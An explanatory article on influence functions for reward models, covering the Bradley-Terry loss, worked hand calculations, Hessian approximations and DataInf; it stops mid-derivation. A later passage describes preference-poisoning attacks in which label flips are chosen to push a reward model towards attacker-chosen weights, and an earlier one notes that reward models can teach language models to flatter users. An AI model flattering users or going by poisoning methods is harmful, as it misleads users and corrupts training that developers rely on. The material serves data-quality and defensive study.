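# Estimating the influence of individual preference pairs on trained reward models

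## What does it mean for one preference pair to influence a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare thousands of pairs of responses, and the developers train the reward model on those comparisons. They then use its scores to guide the training of a language model over far more text than anyone could read. Each comparison is a preference pair, and estimating its influence means working out how much it changed the reward model. The direct way is to retrain the model without that comparison and look at the difference. Doing this for every comparison nearly always takes too much computation, so researchers use methods that estimate the difference without retraining.

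### From a comparison to a reward

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label marking which response was better. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives an example where the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule, while the rejected response opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it.

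A program could check that label. Most preferences are harder to check, and the label is only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need only be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A label can also combine several people's opinions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each rated by three to five annotators on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better". The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and rounded their average. They published the comparisons that came out as ties but didn't train the reward model on them.

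To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, the main study of influence on reward models, did this with Llama-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The usual training loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

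$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that the chosen response wins.

Suppose the reward model gives the rule-keeping poem 1.2 and the other poem 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the label were swapped, the same two scores would give a margin of −0.8 and a loss of 1.17, and training would push the scores in the opposite direction. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt.

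Training adjusts a single set of parameters to lower the average of this loss over all the pairs. Because the pairs share these parameters, one pair can affect the scores of responses it does not contain. For example, an update that widens the margin between two goldfish poems can also shift the scores of poems about other things, or of text unrelated to poetry.

Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. This process also trains the language model towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Min and colleagues give the example of labellers who favour supportive and enthusiastic replies. A reward model trained on their choices may score agreeableness too highly, and the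 language model may then learn to flatter its users.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a variant that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more or less likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was.

### Influence as a "what if" question

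The influence of a preference pair on a reward model is defined only relative to a specified counterfactual. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) specify this counterfactual in three parts: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training example, and the training process that turns the change into a new model. Influence is then the expected value of $B(\theta') - B(\theta)$, where $B$ is the behaviour, $\theta$ is the actual model and $\theta'$ is the model that would have resulted from the change. They studied image classifiers and fine-tuned language models rather than reward models, but the definition applies to reward models unchanged.

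The reward model behaviour that researchers most often measure is the loss on a target set, a small collection of preference pairs whose labels they trust, often called the validation set. The choice of pairs determines what the influence scores measure. To look for labellers who favoured long answers, Min and colleagues built a target set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one. To look for labellers who favoured flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the chosen response was the less sycophantic one. A training pair is harmful with respect to a target set if giving the pair more weight raises the loss on that set, and helpful if it lowers the loss. A training pair in which a long answer was chosen over a short one could easily be harmful for a target set that favours short answers and helpful for one that favours long answers.

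A researcher might instead measure the margin on a single comparison, or the order in which the reward model ranks several responses. A large change in one of these measures can come with little change in the other or in the loss. If a margin rises from 5 to 6, the loss on that comparison falls by about 0.004 and the order of the two responses stays the same. If a margin falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the loss rises by only 0.1, but the reward model now ranks the other response higher. So a preference pair can change which of two closely scored responses ranks higher while hardly affecting the average loss.

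A definition of influence must also specify how the pair is changed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe such changes as shifts of weight. In a training set of $n$ pairs, each pair has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss. Removing a pair lowers its weight by $1/n$, and duplicating it raises the weight by the same amount, apart from a slight rescaling of the whole average. Flipping the label moves the pair's weight to a version with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. This does more than removing the pair, because it also trains the reward model to prefer the other response. Someone who suspects that a label is wrong may care more about the effect of flipping it, since they would probably correct the label rather than remove the pair.

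The obvious training process is to start again from the same initial model with the same settings. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, did this with a small reward model for summaries after dropping the pairs that looked most harmful. Training can also continue from the finished model, as Koh and Liang did with an image classifier. They removed one training image at a time and trained for another 30,000 steps. Methods that need less computation estimate the effect of a single further training step, or of a slight readjustment around the finished model. Li and colleagues found that changing any one of the three parts can change how the training examples rank by influence, even when all the calculations are exact.

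### The leave-one-out effect

The usual reference point is the leave-one-out effect: the change in a measured behaviour when the model is retrained without one pair. If $D$ is the training set, $d_i$ the pair in question, $\theta(D)$ the model that training on $D$ produces and $m$ the measured behaviour, the effect is

$$m\big(\theta(D \setminus d_i)\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big).$$

When $m$ is the loss on a target set, removing a harmful pair lowers the loss, so the change in $m$ is negative. Published influence scores often have the opposite sign. Min and colleagues report the effect of increasing a pair's weight, so their harmful pairs have positive scores. In *Under the Influence*, a study of language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead report the effect of decreasing an example's weight. Calling pairs "harmful" or "helpful" avoids confusion over the sign.

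The definition is simple, but applying it to every pair takes one further training run per pair. Min and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a modest 15,000 pairs, and would have needed 15,000 more runs. Wang and colleagues built their best reward models on a language model with 70 billion parameters. If one training run at that size took 30 hours on one machine (an assumed figure), leaving out each of just 10,000 pairs in turn would take 34 years on that machine. Retraining is more practical with small models. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had a one-billion-parameter model and about 8,500 pairs, and if a run took ten minutes (also an assumption), all the leave-one-out runs would take about two months on one machine. Retraining for a few dozen selected pairs is feasible in many more cases, and is useful for checking a method that needs less computation.

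Randomness in training increases the number of runs needed to measure a pair's influence. A training run depends on the random initial values of any new parameters and on the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data generally produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one draw from a distribution of models. On this view, the difference between one model trained with a pair and one trained without it reflects both the pair's effect and random variation between runs.

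The remedy is to repeat both kinds of run with many random seeds and compare the averages. Measuring every pair's effect with $R$ seeds takes $(n+1)R$ runs, or 150,010 runs for the 15,000-pair example with ten seeds. Ten seeds may well be too few. If a pair's true effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, and the runs are independent, estimating it with a standard error of half its size takes about 800 runs with the pair and 800 without. An effect that small would not be surprising, since one pair in 15,000 contributes so little of the total loss.

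An average effect can also hide how much the effect varies between training runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) imagine two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, yet a developer who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best has more to gain from removing the second. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Neither case involved a reward model, but the problem comes from randomness in training generally, so anyone measuring a preference pair's leave-one-out effect also has to decide whether to report an average,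 a spread or the result of one particular run.

### Why anyone wants the number

The most common reason to estimate a preference pair's influence is to find wrong labels. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the preference data used for language models is noisy. Reviewers could use a ranking by influence to decide which pairs to check first, instead of rechecking tens of thousands by hand. For this purpose, it is natural to measure how a pair affects the reward model's loss on a target set with carefully checked labels.

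Min and colleagues also tried using influence to teach a labeller. In their simulation, an expert, Alice, labels 432 pairs and a less skilled labeller, Bob, labels 8,218. Both score responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob gives these qualities the wrong weights. Influence scores show which of Bob's pairs help or harm the reward model on Alice's set, and an algorithm uses these scores to adjust his weights. This moved Bob's judgements closer to Alice's. The simulation assumes that labellers agree on the scores for each quality, but real labellers would also disagree about those.

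A developer may want to explain one odd judgement, such as a high reward for a reply that flatters the user but gets the facts wrong. The reward margin between that reply and a better one measures this judgement more directly than the loss on a large target set does. The training pairs that most influence the margin are candidate explanations, and reading them may show whether the problem comes from a few bad labels or from a habit shared by many labellers.

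Someone who wants to corrupt a reward model would probably insert or relabel several pairs, so for tampering the relevant question may be what happens when a whole group is removed from the training data. Panda and colleagues used influence estimates to look for training examples planted to steer a language model's opinions. They studied a model trained on instructions and answers, not a reward model, but a developer who buys preference data from outside has the same worry.

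Influence could also be used to value data. Sindlinger and colleagues mention credit and compensation for rights holders among the possible uses. The randomness of training matters here because, if the payment for a comparison were based on a single training run, it would depend partly on how the data happened to be shuffled.

The best-known way to avoid all the retraining is to use an influence function, a first-order estimate of how the trained model would change if one example's weight changed slightly. Multiplying this rate of change by $-1/n$ predicts the effect of removing the example, and the same trained model can be used for every example. The method comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few unusual data points cannot easily upset. Frank Hampel set out the underlying idea, the influence curve, in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg used an empirical version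 in 1980 to find the cases with the most effect on a regression. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Large neural networks rarely meet that condition, so predictions for a reward model are approximate and need to be checked against actual retraining.

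## What decides how hard a single pair pushes?

The estimated influence of a preference pair depends on how far the reward model's prediction is from the pair's label, how little the other pairs constrain the parameters it affects, and how closely the pair resembles the target. These factors follow from applying the influence function to the Bradley-Terry loss.

### The gradient of one pair

Let $\Delta_i$ be the margin of pair $i$, so that its loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta_i))$. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the parameters:

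$$g_i = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,v_i, \qquad v_i = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r).$$

The vector $v_i$ is the difference between the reward gradients of the two responses, and it points in the direction that widens the margin fastest. The factor in front of it is the probability that the reward model assigns to the opposite label. Training moves against the loss gradient, so a step on this pair moves the parameters along $v_i$, and the step is larger when the model assigns the given label a lower probability. For the two goldfish poems, with a margin of 0.8, the factor is 0.31, and it would be 0.69 if the label were swapped.

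*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this weighting "implicit hard-example mining", because it vanishes as the model becomes confident. The factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and rises towards 1 as the model misranks the pair by a wider margin, reaching 0.993 at a margin of −5. The guide's statement that the gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores is therefore not quite right.

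The length of $v_i$ also matters. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied it in reward models built on language models of two and three billion parameters. These models turn each response into a vector $h$, its internal representation, and a final layer with weights $w$ computes the reward from $h$. The part of $v_i$ for those weights is exactly $h_c - h_r$, so its length is the distance between the two representations. Under a smoothness assumption, this distance also limits the length of the rest of $v_i$. The researchers found that gradients grew with this distance within groups of pairs that had nearly equal margins.

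Two pairs with equally surprising labels can therefore produce very different training steps. One of the team's examples pairs a refusal of a harmful request with a reply that complies, and the two representations are far apart. Another pairs correct code with a near-copy that has one logical error, and the gradients of the two responses almost cancel. Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by its representation distance relative to a running average, which improved accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard reward model benchmark by more than five per cent.

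### From a gradient to a change in behaviour

The next step is to work out where the parameters settle if one pair's weight changes. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the summed loss $L(\theta)$, where the gradients of all the pairs add up to zero. Now give pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the gradients must balance again:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, g_i(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

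Close to the old minimum, $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)$ is approximately $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Solving for the change in parameters gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i = \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,H^{-1}v_i.$$

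Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ estimates the effect of removing the pair. Both Koh and Liang and Min et al. average the loss instead of summing it, which shrinks the Hessian and the change in the pair's weight by the same factor, so the estimated effect is the same.

For any measured behaviour $m$, multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of $m$ gives the change in behaviour. If $m$ is the margin of a target pair $t$, its gradient is $v_t$, and the influence per unit of added weight is

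$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\; v_t^\top H^{-1} v_i.$$

If $m$ is the loss on the target pair, the expression gains a factor of $-(1-\sigma(\Delta_t))$. The training pair is then helpful if $v_t^\top H^{-1}v_i$ is positive and harmful if it is negative. The extra factor also gives a target pair with a margin of 0 about 75 times the weight of one with a margin of 5, other things being equal, so a few pairs with low or negative margins can dominate a large target set.

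Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived the equivalent formula for DPO. It uses gradients of the responses' log-probabilities instead of reward gradients, and scales the result by a constant $\beta$ that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. To save computation, they replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally constrained.

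### Surprise, scarcity and similarity

A surprising label has more influence because the pair's gradient is still large after training. This effect can be seen in leaderboards, many of which fit the Bradley-Terry model to votes, with one score per language model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence scores to search 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous chatbots. Removing two votes changed which model came first. In those votes, the leading model had lost to models ranked 22nd and 45th.

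A pair's surprise depends on the model as well as the pair, because it is calculated from the margin the model assigns. Zhang and colleagues found that a pair could help one DPO-trained model and harm another. When they selected training pairs for several models, the selections overlapped more within a model family than between families. Surprise can also disappear during training. A large reward model may memorise a wrong label, which makes the pair's margin large and its gradient almost zero. The formula would then give that pair little influence, even if it had a considerable effect earlier in the run.

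Scarcity enters through the Hessian. When the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the Hessian is

$$H = \sum_j \sigma(\Delta_j)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_j)\big)\,v_j v_j^\top.$$

Each pair adds curvature to the loss along its own direction $v_j$, and adds the most when the model gives both responses a near-equal probability of being preferred. In directions where many pairs have added curvature, moving the parameters would raise the loss on all of them, so a single pair cannot move the parameters far. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples. The inverse Hessian divides the gradient by the curvature, so the same gradient moves the parameters further in directions that little other data constrains.

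Pairs of near-identical responses can have more influence than their small gradients suggest. Suppose a group of coding pairs all have very short vectors $v_j$ along a direction that no other pairs use. Their gradients are small, but the curvature they create is even smaller, because it shrinks with the square of the length. For a target pair of the same kind, the two effects cancel, so the short vectors do not reduce the influence on its margin. They cancel only if training reaches the minimum without regularization (an added penalty on large weights). An ordinary training run stops earlier, so the weak gradients that Xie and colleagues measured leave those directions undertrained.

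Similarity depends on whether the training pair and the target pair move the parameters in related directions. Comparing $v_i$ and $v_t$ directly can be misleading because it ignores which features occur together, which the Hessian captures. Suppose polite responses in the training data are usually also long, and labellers prefer the combination. The data then constrain the sum of the two weights more tightly than either weight alone. A pair whose responses differ only in politeness raises the weight on politeness, and the weight on length falls to compensate. The pair therefore harms a target pair that favours the longer response, even though the two pairs have no feature in common. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix would give an influence of zero.

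Koh and Liang tested what these terms contribute using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the surprise term, the formula gave high influence to many images that should have had almost none. Without the Hessian, it marked every training 7 as helpful for a test image of a 7. Many training 7s were actually harmful, because they looked so different from the test image that they lowered the model's confidence that it was a 7. With a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic regression loss applied to the difference between two responses' features, so these results carry over to linear reward models, though they may not hold as neatly for neural networks.

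### Ten comparisons worked by hand

The estimate can be checked exactly for a reward model with a single parameter. Suppose the two responses in each of ten comparisons differ in one feature, such as whether the response contains an example. Labellers chose the response with the feature in eight pairs (favouring pairs) and the response without it in the other two (opposing pairs). The reward is a weight $w$ if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, so the margin is $w$ for a favouring pair and $-w$ for an opposing pair.

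Without regularization, the best weight makes the predicted probability match the observed share, so $\sigma(w)=0.8$ and $w=\ln 4=1.386$. In general, the best weight is the logarithm of the ratio of favouring to opposing pairs. Each comparison adds $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ to the Hessian of the summed loss, for a total of 1.6. Each of the eight favouring pairs has a gradient of −0.2 and each of the two opposing pairs has a gradient of +0.8, so the gradients sum to zero.

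Removing an opposing pair should therefore change the weight by about $0.8/1.6=0.5$. With eight favouring pairs left against one, the exact weight is $\ln 8$. The table compares the estimates with the exact changes.

| Change to the data | New weight | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remove one opposing pair | ln 8 = 2.079 | +0.693 | +0.500 |
| Remove one favouring pair | ln 3.5 = 1.253 | −0.134 | −0.125 |
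| Flip one opposing pair | ln 9 = 2.197 | +0.811 | +0.625 |
| Flip one favouring pair | ln 2.333 = 0.847 | −0.539 | −0.625 |

Removing one of the two opposing pairs, which are in the minority, changes the weight about five times as much as removing one favouring pair. The estimated ratio is four. The effect is the same whether the opposing labels are mistakes or the honest views of people who dislike examples, because the calculation uses only the labels and the margins, not the labellers' reasons.

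Flipping a pair's label has a larger effect than removing the pair, but how much larger depends on the pair. For an opposing pair, removal achieves most of the effect of a flip (0.693 out of 0.811). For a favouring pair, a flip changes the weight four times as much as removal does. Correcting a label that contradicts the reward model's ranking is therefore only slightly better than deleting the pair, while wrongly flipping a label that agrees with the ranking does far more damage than deleting the pair would.

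The amount of data also matters. With 80 favouring pairs and 20 opposing ones, the weight is still $\ln 4$ and an opposing label is as surprising as before, but the Hessian is 16. Removing one opposing pair now changes the weight by an estimated 0.050, against a true change of 0.051. Both the effect and the error in the estimate are much smaller than with less data.

### Why the estimate can fall short

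The first-order estimate treats the curvature as fixed, when in fact it changes in two ways. Removing a pair takes away the curvature that the pair itself supplied. In the ten-comparison example, that is a tenth of the total. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by calculating the Hessian without the pair. In logistic regression, the correction amounts to dividing the estimate by $1-h_i$, where

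$$h_i=\sigma(\Delta_i)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,v_i^\top H^{-1}v_i$$

is the pair's leverage, its own share of the curvature in its direction. With a leverage of 0.1, the estimate for removing an opposing pair rises from 0.5 to 0.556. The estimate for removing a favouring pair goes from −0.125 to −0.139, slightly past the true value of −0.134.

The rest of the error arises because the curvature also changes as the weight moves. Removing an opposing pair makes the model more confident, which lowers the curvature, so the weight moves further than predicted. Flipping a favouring pair makes the model less confident, which raises the curvature, so the weight moves less than predicted. This is why the estimate in the last row of the table is too large, while the other three are too small.

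The estimate's error has no upper limit. With nine favouring pairs and one opposing pair, the estimated change in the weight from removing the opposing pair is exactly 1. The true change is infinite, because once all nine remaining labels agree, a larger weight always lowers the loss. Regularization or a fixed number of training steps would keep the weight finite, but the result would then depend on those settings as well as on the data.

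Large reward models have some of the conditions that make these errors worse. In a linear model without regularization, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of pairs. Rubinstein and Hopkins found the largest underestimates where there were few examples per parameter and little regularization, in logistic regression on images, text and audio. Min and colleagues trained their reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of weights added to a large model, but they still had about 42 million trained parameters and 15,000 pairs. With the linear formula, 15,000 pairs could supply curvature in at most 15,000 directions, so the Hessian would have no inverse unless the researchers added a constant to its diagonal, as practical approximations do.

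Influence estimates that are too small can still rank pairs correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of examples from logistic regression models trained on five datasets. The estimates were usually too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99. Their analysis does not guarantee a correct ranking. When they removed identical copies of one example, the estimates fell furthest short where few other examples lay in the same direction, so a pair with rare content could rank too low. They also constructed groups for which the estimate had the opposite sign to the more accurate calculation that updates the Hessian.

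### What a label flip adds to the loss

Flipping a label has a simpler effect on the loss than removing the pair. The loss with the flipped label is $-\log\sigma(-\Delta_i)$, and subtracting the original loss leaves exactly $\Delta_i$. A flip therefore adds the pair's old margin, 0.8 for the goldfish poems, to the training loss. This shifts the total gradient by the margin's gradient, $v_i$, with no surprise factor.

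*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this identity to study attackers who flip labels. Its main result concerns log-linear DPO, where a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. The constant cancels when the loss compares two responses, so a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, regardless of the current parameters. The same holds for a reward model with a linear reward, without the factor $\beta$.

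In the ten-comparison example, the gradient of the original loss is $10\sigma(w)-8$. By the identity, flipping an opposing pair shifts this gradient by −1 at every $w$, so the new minimum lies where the original gradient equals 1. There $\sigma(w)=0.9$, so $w=\ln 9$, which matches the table. An attacker who wants a particular set of weights can thus look for a combination of flips whose fixed vectors add up to the required shift. The size of that shift also sets a minimum number of flips.

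Equal shifts in the gradient can change the parameters by different amounts. Flipping one favouring pair and flipping one opposing pair shift the gradient equally in opposite directions, but the weight moves by 0.539 in one case and 0.811 in the other. To first order, flipping a pair changes the parameters by $-H^{-1}v_i$, so ranking pairs by the effect of flipping them can give a very different order from ranking them by the effect of removing them. Removing a pair with a margin of 5 has almost no effect because its gradient is tiny, but flipping it could change the model as much as flipping a pair with a margin of 0.

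In a neural reward model, the flip still shifts the gradient by exactly $v_i$ at any given parameter values, but $v_i$ changes during training. For example, if the reward is $ab$ when a feature is present, where $a$ and $b$ are trained parameters, its gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(b,a)$. The reward is 1 both at $a=b=1$ and at $a=2$, $b=0.5$, but the gradient is $(1,1)$ in the first case and $(0.5,2)$ in the second.

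Real reward models multiply trained quantities in the same way. The final layer's part of $v_i$ depends on the representations, which change when the earlier layers change, and the earlier layers' part depends on the final layer's weights. If developers freeze the language model and train only the final layer, the representations stay fixed and the identity gives a constant vector again. If they train the earlier layers too, flips chosen to cancel the gradient at one parameter setting make that setting a possible stopping point but don't guarantee that training will end there, as Yang and colleagues point out for neural DPO.

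## How are influence scores computed for a large reward model?

An influence score combines the gradient of the target loss, the gradient of the training pair's loss and the inverse Hessian. Both gradients are easy to compute, because training uses the same kind of gradient. The inverse Hessian of a large reward model is too big to compute, so every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute.

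### The size of the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter, so for a reward model with eight billion parameters it would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries and fill 256 exabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore usually restrict the calculation to the LoRA weights. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At a rank of 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gets 131,072 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

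If the developers trained the reward model with LoRA, this restriction misses almost no influence, because retraining would also keep the original weights fixed. If they trained all the weights, the scores miss any influence that passes through the weights left out. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used a rank of 8 on their one-billion-parameter model, which gave about 1.2 million LoRA weights. The Hessian for those weights alone would still take 5.8 terabytes to store. For the 42 million weights used by Min and colleagues, it would take about 7 petabytes.

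The inverse may not exist either. Doubling one of LoRA's thin matrices and halving the other leaves every reward unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction, however much data there is. If training stops early, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry. The inverse then scales a direction with curvature $h$ by $1/(h+\lambda)$ instead of $1/h$. This changes little when $h$ is much larger than $\lambda$, but when $h$ is much smaller, the factor is about $1/\lambda$ regardless of the data.

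Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the reward itself. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this leaves the same sum of $\sigma(\Delta_j)(1-\sigma(\Delta_j))\,v_jv_j^\top$ as for a linear reward, which has no negative curvature. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the damped version estimates how the parameters change when one example gets extra weight, while penalties keep the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their current values. This change is well defined even for a model that stopped training early, but it is a different quantity from the change that retraining from the start would produce.

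### Solving for one vector

The score of pair $i$ is $-g_t^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the target loss and $g_i$ is the pair's training gradient. Since $H$ is symmetric, a researcher can compute the vector $x=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_t$ without forming the whole inverse, then score every training pair as $-x^\top g_i$. Finding $x$ takes most of the computation, but it is needed only once per target, however many training pairs there are.

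The conjugate gradient method finds $x$ by minimising $\tfrac12x^\top(H+\lambda I)x-g_t^\top x$, whose lowest point is the required vector. It uses the Hessian only in products with a vector $p$. Software can compute $Hp$ without storing $H$, by taking the gradient of the loss, forming its dot product with $p$ and differentiating again. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias applied the method as follows:

1. Set $x=0$, and set both the residual $r$ and the search direction $p$ to $g_t$.
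2. Draw 20 training pairs and compute $q=Hp+\lambda p$ on them, with $\lambda=0.01$.
3. Add $\alpha p$ to $x$ and subtract $\alpha q$ from $r$, where $\alpha=(r^\top r)/(p^\top q)$ is the step that minimises the function along $p$.
4. Stop if $r$ is short enough or the iteration limit is reached. Otherwise, set $p$ to the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction, and return to step 2.

They ran this calculation for each of 100 target pairs and averaged the scores. If the solutions were exact, averaging the 100 target gradients first would have given the same result in a single run. They don't report a running time, but they describe the calculation as computationally demanding even at small scales.

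The small batches are a weakness. Conjugate gradients converge quickly because each new direction preserves the progress made along earlier ones, but only if the matrix stays the same. Grosse and colleagues call the method "inherently a full-batch algorithm". Drawing 20 new pairs at each step changes the matrix, so later steps can undo earlier progress. The Gauss-Newton part of the curvature from 20 pairs also covers at most 20 of the 1.2 million directions, so the damping sets the scale in nearly all the others.

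A newer method called LiSSA copes better with small batches. It starts from $r_0=g_t$ and repeats

$$r_j=g_t+\big(I-\alpha(H+\lambda I)\big)r_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. Multiplying the final $r_j$ by $\alpha$ gives the estimate of $x$. With one parameter, no damping and $\alpha=1$, this is the series $1/h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$. The ten comparisons worked by hand have an average curvature of 0.16, and ten steps reach 85 per cent of the true inverse. With a curvature of 0.001, ten steps reach about 1 per cent. LiSSA is therefore slowest in the directions that the data barely constrain, where the inverse is largest. According to Grosse and colleagues, accurate results often take thousands of steps, each costing at least as much as a gradient.

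### DataInf's closed form

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid repeated steps altogether. They treat each layer separately and replace its Hessian with the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ over the training examples. They then swap the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Each matrix on the right has a simple exact inverse. Substituting it gives the score of pair $k$ in one layer, and adding up the layers gives the full score:

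$$\frac1\lambda\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\frac{(g_t^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda+g_i^\top g_i}-g_t^\top g_k\Big).$$

A positive score means the pair is harmful. The last term measures how similar the pair's gradient is to the target gradient. The sum discounts similarity from directions shared with many other training gradients. With $n$ pairs and $d$ parameters in a layer, the computation grows with $nd$, compared with $nd^2+d^3$ for inverting the layer's matrix exactly.

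The swap can change the size of the scores considerably. In the ten-comparison example, the average squared gradient is 0.16, and Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of that, or 0.016. The inverse of the average is then 5.7, but the average of the inverses is 14.6. The swap therefore raises the estimated effect of removing an opposing pair from 0.45 to 1.17, compared with a true change of 0.69. With one parameter, all the scores grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

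With many parameters, the swap can also change the order. When $\lambda$ is small, DataInf scales a direction by roughly $(1-c)/\lambda$, where $c$ is the average squared cosine between that direction and the training gradients. An exact inverse might shrink a heavily constrained direction a thousandfold relative to an unconstrained one, but DataInf can do this only if nearly all the training gradients lie along the constrained direction. The method therefore corrects for a strong component that most pairs share, but barely corrects for a direction that matters to a few per cent of them.

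Kwon and colleagues proved that the error in a layer's inverse grows at most with the square of the layer's number of parameters, provided that the gradients and the damping stay bounded. This is a worst case, but it suggests that DataInf suits LoRA at low ranks. They tested DataInf on RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained to classify text. The model is small enough that they could also calculate the damped, layer-by-layer formula exactly. On a paraphrase task with rank 1, DataInf's scores correlated at 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for plain gradient dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA with ten steps. On another task, computing 4,500 scores took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and over three hours with the exact calculation.

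DataInf's correlation with the exact formula's scores generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4. Min and colleagues used a rank of 16 on a much larger model, for which an exact calculation was infeasible. How closely DataInf matches the exact formula on their reward model is therefore unknown.

### Compressing the gradients

DataInf normally goes through the training data twice. The first pass multiplies each gradient $g_i$ by $(g_t^\top g_i)/(\lambda+g_i^\top g_i)$ and sums the results into one vector. The second pass takes the dot product of that vector with every gradient. Storing the gradients would avoid the second pass, but each gradient takes 160 MB in Min and colleagues' model, so 100,000 pairs would need 15.6 terabytes.

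The team compressed each gradient while roughly preserving its dot products with the others. They shuffled the gradient's 41,947,136 entries, multiplied each by a random sign, divided the result into 65,536 equal bins and added up the entries in each bin, using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. A compressed gradient takes 256 KB, so 100,000 of them fit into 24.4 GB.

A bin with two entries shows why this works. Suppose one gradient has the entries $a_1$ and $a_2$, another has $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the random signs are $s_1$ and $s_2$. The product of the two sums is

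$$(s_1a_1+s_2a_2)(s_1b_1+s_2b_2)=a_1b_1+a_2b_2+s_1s_2(a_1b_2+a_2b_1).$$

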